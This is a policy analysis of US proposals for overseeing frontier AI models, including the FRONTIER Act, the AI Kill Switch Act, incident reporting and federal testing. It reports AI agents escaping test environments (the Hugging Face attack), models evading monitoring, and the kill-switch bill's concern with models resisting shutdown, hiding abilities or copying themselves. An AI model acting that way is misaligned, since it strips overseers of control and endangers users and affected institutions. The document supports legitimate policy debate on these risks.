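The main difficulty for developers is planning around a risk they can't measure. Chavez's firm has launched a service that sends each task to the most suitable frontier model. He says that no due diligence can put a price on losing a model without warning, and that his earlier companies coped with demanding privacy laws because they could read the laws. His argument is stronger than the example of his firm, since customers might want its service more after seeing a model disappear. A start-up that has built its product on one model would not get that benefit.

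Exporters face a similar problem. The administration has a programme to promote American AI abroad, but it abruptly cut off foreign access to two of the best American models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that this showed the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers.

Infrastructure operators need to know what attackers may soon be able to do. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026) quotes an article warning that many security staff at infrastructure companies will not know how models score on the government's tests. A water company might reasonably postpone replacing an old control system if it thought attacks on such systems were still difficult. The company also can't see the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so it doesn't know whether applying is worth the effort.

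Congress has to decide by 11 December whether to extend CISA 2015, which Gold Eagle depends on. Members may get private briefings, but they have no published figures on what the clearinghouse has achieved. State legislators lack information too. In August, California's legislature was considering a voluntary scheme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems. Becker (2026), in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, writes that none of the legislators could read the federal framework, so they couldn't decide whether to copy it, add to it or depart from it.

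CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing the reports that helped researchers check the government's judgements. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes the halt as a pause while officials implement the order. But the order requires agencies to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, so implementation has no obvious end. Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, says reporters can't find out whether early access has favoured people with political connections, but does not claim that it has.

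Chavez, Hendrix and Becker all wrote in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, so they had reason to emphasise the harm, and none of them gives a figure for it. But their claim that outsiders can't read the rules is easy to confirm, and the June suspension showed that the risk to customers was real.

### The argument for flexibility

Officials reply that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, which would hold it back. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that on 1 October Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry. Scott Kupor of the AI task force has also objected to fixed rules. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official, told CyberScoop that older procedures, in which agencies took days or weeks to discuss a flaw, no longer work when models can find flaws in seconds.

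Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic within 18 days, while an ordinary regulation with a public comment period can take months or years.

The need to change rules quickly is a poor reason to hide them. CISA adds flaws to its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list as it confirms attacks. Officials could likewise publish a dated version of the unclassified parts of the testing framework and replace it a month later. Flexibility is a better reason for making requests privately, because a phone call is faster than any written rule in an emergency. Officials could still disclose a request soon afterwards, as OpenAI did on the day it limited GPT-5.6.

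## What competing proposals would put in place

Most critics want the administration to publish its rules for frontier models, but they disagree about what the rules should be. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. It thought officials had not worked out which safety practices would satisfy them for a model as capable as Mythos. The unpublished August framework may have settled some of this.

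The competing proposals range from asking developers for a few weeks' access to fining them up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

### Voluntary testing with little new law

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues for keeping roughly what existed before Trump's June order. Loesel works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and takes up an idea from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that needs no new statute. Developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, and officials would look for threats and respond through existing channels.

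Loesel worries about political abuse. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required security assessments of public AI services. Regulators then started to withhold approval until a model fitted "core socialist values". An American government that could block a company's revenue might likewise start by asking about cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese regulators don't have to defend their decisions before independent courts, but American officials would still face the temptation to abuse that power.

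But officials already had a chokepoint in their export powers, and they used it against Anthropic five weeks after Loesel wrote on 7 May. The lack of a new law didn't prevent that export order, and it left the company without a hearing or a deadline. A defender of the voluntary approach could reply that Congress should narrow the export powers rather than create another power that officials could abuse. That seems a good reply, but narrowing those powers would also require legislation.

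### A legal power to restrict models

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override the decision. These safeguards would apply regardless of which law officials relied on, and would also cover open-weight models. As an example of what could happen without them, it imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It leaves Congress to decide what would trigger a restriction and how long one could last.

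The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fills in those details. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. Under its emergency section:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means one that is present or impending, with roughly the same threshold of harm as in California's law.
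2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
4. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with new findings.

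Commerce would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish redacted versions of the final ones. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, so defenders could keep their access. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would improve on what happened in June. But officials might avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned about.

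The protection against political abuse is limited. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Commerce lifted its June controls after 18 days, so a similar provisional order would have ended before a court could review it. The exception for constitutional claims seems to cover only challenges to the statute or the Secretary's authority. It might not help a company that believes a particular order punished it for its speech, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would also conduct the hearing.

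The case for this arrangement is that if a judge could suspend an order on the first day, a dangerous model might keep running during the litigation. That risk is a much stronger reason to delay ordinary review than to delay a claim of retaliation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) takes a different approach. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day. Companies that sell access to the most expensive models would have to be able to suspend users, stop the model from running and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include:

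- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An order would have no time limit. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

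The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but OpenAI's agents launched that attack during a test, so the exclusion might apply. The Secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Lawmakers would do better to clarify the exclusion in the bill before an emergency occurs.

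TechRepublic also raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the officials who write the rules to consider both the danger to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model or returning to an earlier version. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a harder objection, that clever models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves or disabling the switch. This is mostly a reason to test the switch regularly, although the company could not shut down a copy running on someone else's computers.

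Neither bill can do much about foreign models. A Chinese developer with no American business could ignore an order, and customers abroad could switch to its products. In CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, five Democratic senators warn that opaque interventions could make Chinese alternatives more widely accepted. Published orders with an end date would probably worry customers less than the June letter did, but they would still worry some.

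Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action in September beyond referral to two House committees, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed that bill as in committee in late August. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained. Unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, and Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the industry group Chamber of Progress is already lobbying the next Congress.

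### Compulsory incident reports and investigations

The Institute for Law and AI would start by getting the government more information. Its US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, said at an event in August that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold wants mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government response planned in advance.

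The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if somebody might soon die or be seriously injured. Unlike California's law, it would count losing control of a model as an incident even if nobody got hurt. Developers would probably have to report an agent that escaped a test and copied a hospital's patient records, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Every three months, large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But the reports would be confidential, and the bill wouldn't require anyone to tell the hospital that its records had been copied.

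The bills differ more on investigation. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could order a new outside assessment of a developer after an incident, but only if the developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue subpoenas and, after a shutdown order, conduct on-site inspections. Its reporting deadline is longer, at 15 days, and the exclusion for testing would leave out many of the incidents that worry Arnold.

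A reporting duty can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching its old test runs, and a developer that never searched would have nothing to report. Developers have less reason to avoid searching if an investigator may later read the same records, so Arnold's proposed power to investigate is the natural remedy, provided the government has investigators who can read them.

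The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It isn't clear whether existing laws count as new. If they do, developers' duties under state law could end on the day of enactment, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting system and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. State attorneys general could sue under the federal rules once those applied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders in September that states should keep the right to go further.

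### Independent testing to federal standards

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want the government to define what makes a model safe and to test for it. On 13 October they wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they said companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things.

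The letter proposes that CAISI (which it calls by its newer name, CAISSI) write measurable standards for models and for the places where developers train and test them. CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would become federal test sites. Universities, independent research groups and qualified companies would also test models.

Access matters because companies and the auditors they pick now do almost all the testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. It could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements covered others. A federal laboratory would not need OpenAI's goodwill to get its next contract.

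It would still need the model, though. A letter from two senators can't compel a developer to hand one over, and neither can CAISI. Several proposals would supply that power:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want binding standards, set by the government, and compulsory independent audits.
- The Brennan Center notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them.
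- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers above a threshold of computing power submit models to the Energy Department before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.

All these arrangements are open to regulatory capture, in which the companies come to control the people who check them. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to. The largest companies can also spare the most staff to help write the standards, so the rules could suit those companies' existing methods and burden their smaller rivals.

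The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by Commerce. The verifier would have to prove its independence from the industry and report at least every six months to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, so the developer's managers could not ask for a softer version first. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and an injured person could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct. A careless verifier might lose its licence but would have little reason to fear a lawsuit. Letting Commerce assign verifiers would reduce their incentive to please developers.

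Another question is whether one department should both test developers' models and punish developers. In an article on Germany's new AI security institute, LawAI discusses industry groups' fear that a tester close to regulators would not get developers' confidential information. CAISI already has this problem because it is in the same department as the export-control bureau. The FRONTIER Act would also give that department the power to issue emergency orders. Using the national laboratories would separate the two roles more, but developers would have to deal with another government body.

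All of this depends on funding. Britain's institute has £66 million a year, according to LawAI, several times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had earlier circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The FRONTIER Act does not include such a sum.

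### Rebuilding CISA and the existing channels

Two proposals would rely on existing agencies. The Brennan Center argues that testing and sharing information won't prevent a cyber catastrophe unless the administration also revives federal agencies' expertise. Before Gold Eagle existed, House members asked the office of Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, to plan with industry for large volumes of AI-found flaws and to expand trusted defenders' access to the models (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). His office could have done this without a new clearinghouse in the Treasury.

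Cantwell and Rounds addressed the same problem in a second letter on 17 November, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). They cited old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. AI had found the flaws the month before, and governments and companies had taken sites offline to patch them. The senators want CISA to get defensive AI tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses, and NIST to write standards for the tools and the agents that run them. They also stress protecting exposed systems immediately, before a permanent fix is ready.

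Besides its proposals for existing bodies, the letter calls for a national competition to find and fix flaws, building on the Institute for Progress's Operation Patchlight. NIST would measure the speed and reliability of the fixes, producing the kind of figures that Gold Eagle has not published.

Repairing software is the only approach here that protects a hospital equally well against an American model, a Chinese one and a human attacker, because a patch works regardless of who found the flaw. It also keeps no tools from defenders. However, it does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and it is slow because CISA first has to replace the staff it lost. Its weak point is that Congress has to keep paying for staff after the current alarm has passed.

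The approaches compare as follows. Compulsory reporting has no column because both bills include it.

| | Voluntary testing | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Federal testing | Rebuilt CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | None needed | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security, through CISA | New statute, if developers must take part | Mostly existing powers |
| **Trigger** | Materially new abilities | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside testing | A model to test against the standards | A reported flaw |
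| **Time limit** | A few weeks' access | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | None | Not specified | No hold on models |
| **Appeal** | Developer can refuse | Hearing at Commerce, then court | Petition, then court | Not specified | Nothing to appeal |
| **Publication** | Not required | Final orders, redacted | Report to Congress | Presumably the standards | Advisories on flaws |
| **Funding** | CAISI's existing budget | Developers' fees, for registration only | None | More for CAISI, no amount given | More for CISA, no amount given |
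| **Open-weight models** | Developers may join | Included | Mostly outside | Can be tested before release | Makes no difference |

An order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of an open-weight model, but it would bind only the developer and those who knowingly act with it, so a stranger who had already downloaded the weights would probably be free to use them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it usually would not cover a developer that only published its weights.

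### Hospital software on day 10

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 May. On 10 March, testers find that the model can break into a patient-records program used by 900 hospitals.

| | Who decides about the model | Who must hear of it | What officials can delay | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
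| **Voluntary testing** | The developer | Nobody, though officials would probably tell the program's maker | Nothing without consent | Nobody has a formal route |
| **Center for American Progress** | The executive branch | The public, if officials restrict the model | Release, for a time | The developer in court, perhaps Congress |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The Commerce Secretary | The developer and Congress, later the public | Release, partners' access and internal use | The developer |
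| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The developer | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| **Incident reports alone** | The developer | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
| **Federal testing** | The testing agency, if its standards bind | The developer | Release until the model passes, if the standards bind | The developer, if Congress provides a route |
| **Rebuilt CISA** | The developer | The program's maker, then the hospitals | Publication of the flaw | The maker, over timing |

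The AI Kill Switch Act and the reporting rules would have no effect here because both depend on an incident, and nobody has attacked a hospital. If the model had left its test environment and entered a real hospital's system, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would probably apply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would first have to decide whether the risk is imminent. The developer could argue that the public release is seven weeks away and that it will train the model to refuse such requests. The Secretary could argue that partners get the model in three weeks, and that a long failure of patient records at 900 hospitals might well seriously injure more than 50 people, which is enough under the bill. Both positions are reasonable, and the bill's phrase "present or impending" doesn't settle which is right.

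If the Secretary served a provisional order on 15 March, Congress would know by 18 March. The developer would have until 25 March to request a hearing, and the decision would come by 24 April. A final order issued that day would last until 23 July, and only then could the developer challenge it in court on ordinary grounds. The developer might argue that a downloadable Chinese model can do the same thing. That argument might fail even if true, because the bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

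The order could exempt the hospital program's maker so that its engineers could use the model to look for related flaws. But neither bill requires officials to tell the maker about the flaw. If government testers found the flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process might apply, and an agency could ask to keep it secret.

If the maker instead heard of the flaw at once, and had a patch six weeks later, the patch would come out on 21 April. If hospitals then patched at the typical pace for flaws under attack, half would still be exposed after 87 days, in mid-July. By the British estimate, counted from the day of the test, open or foreign models of similar skill could arrive from about 10 July. The order would still be in force then, but it would no longer keep the ability away from attackers. If a better-staffed CISA helped hospitals patch twice as fast, half would be safe by early June.
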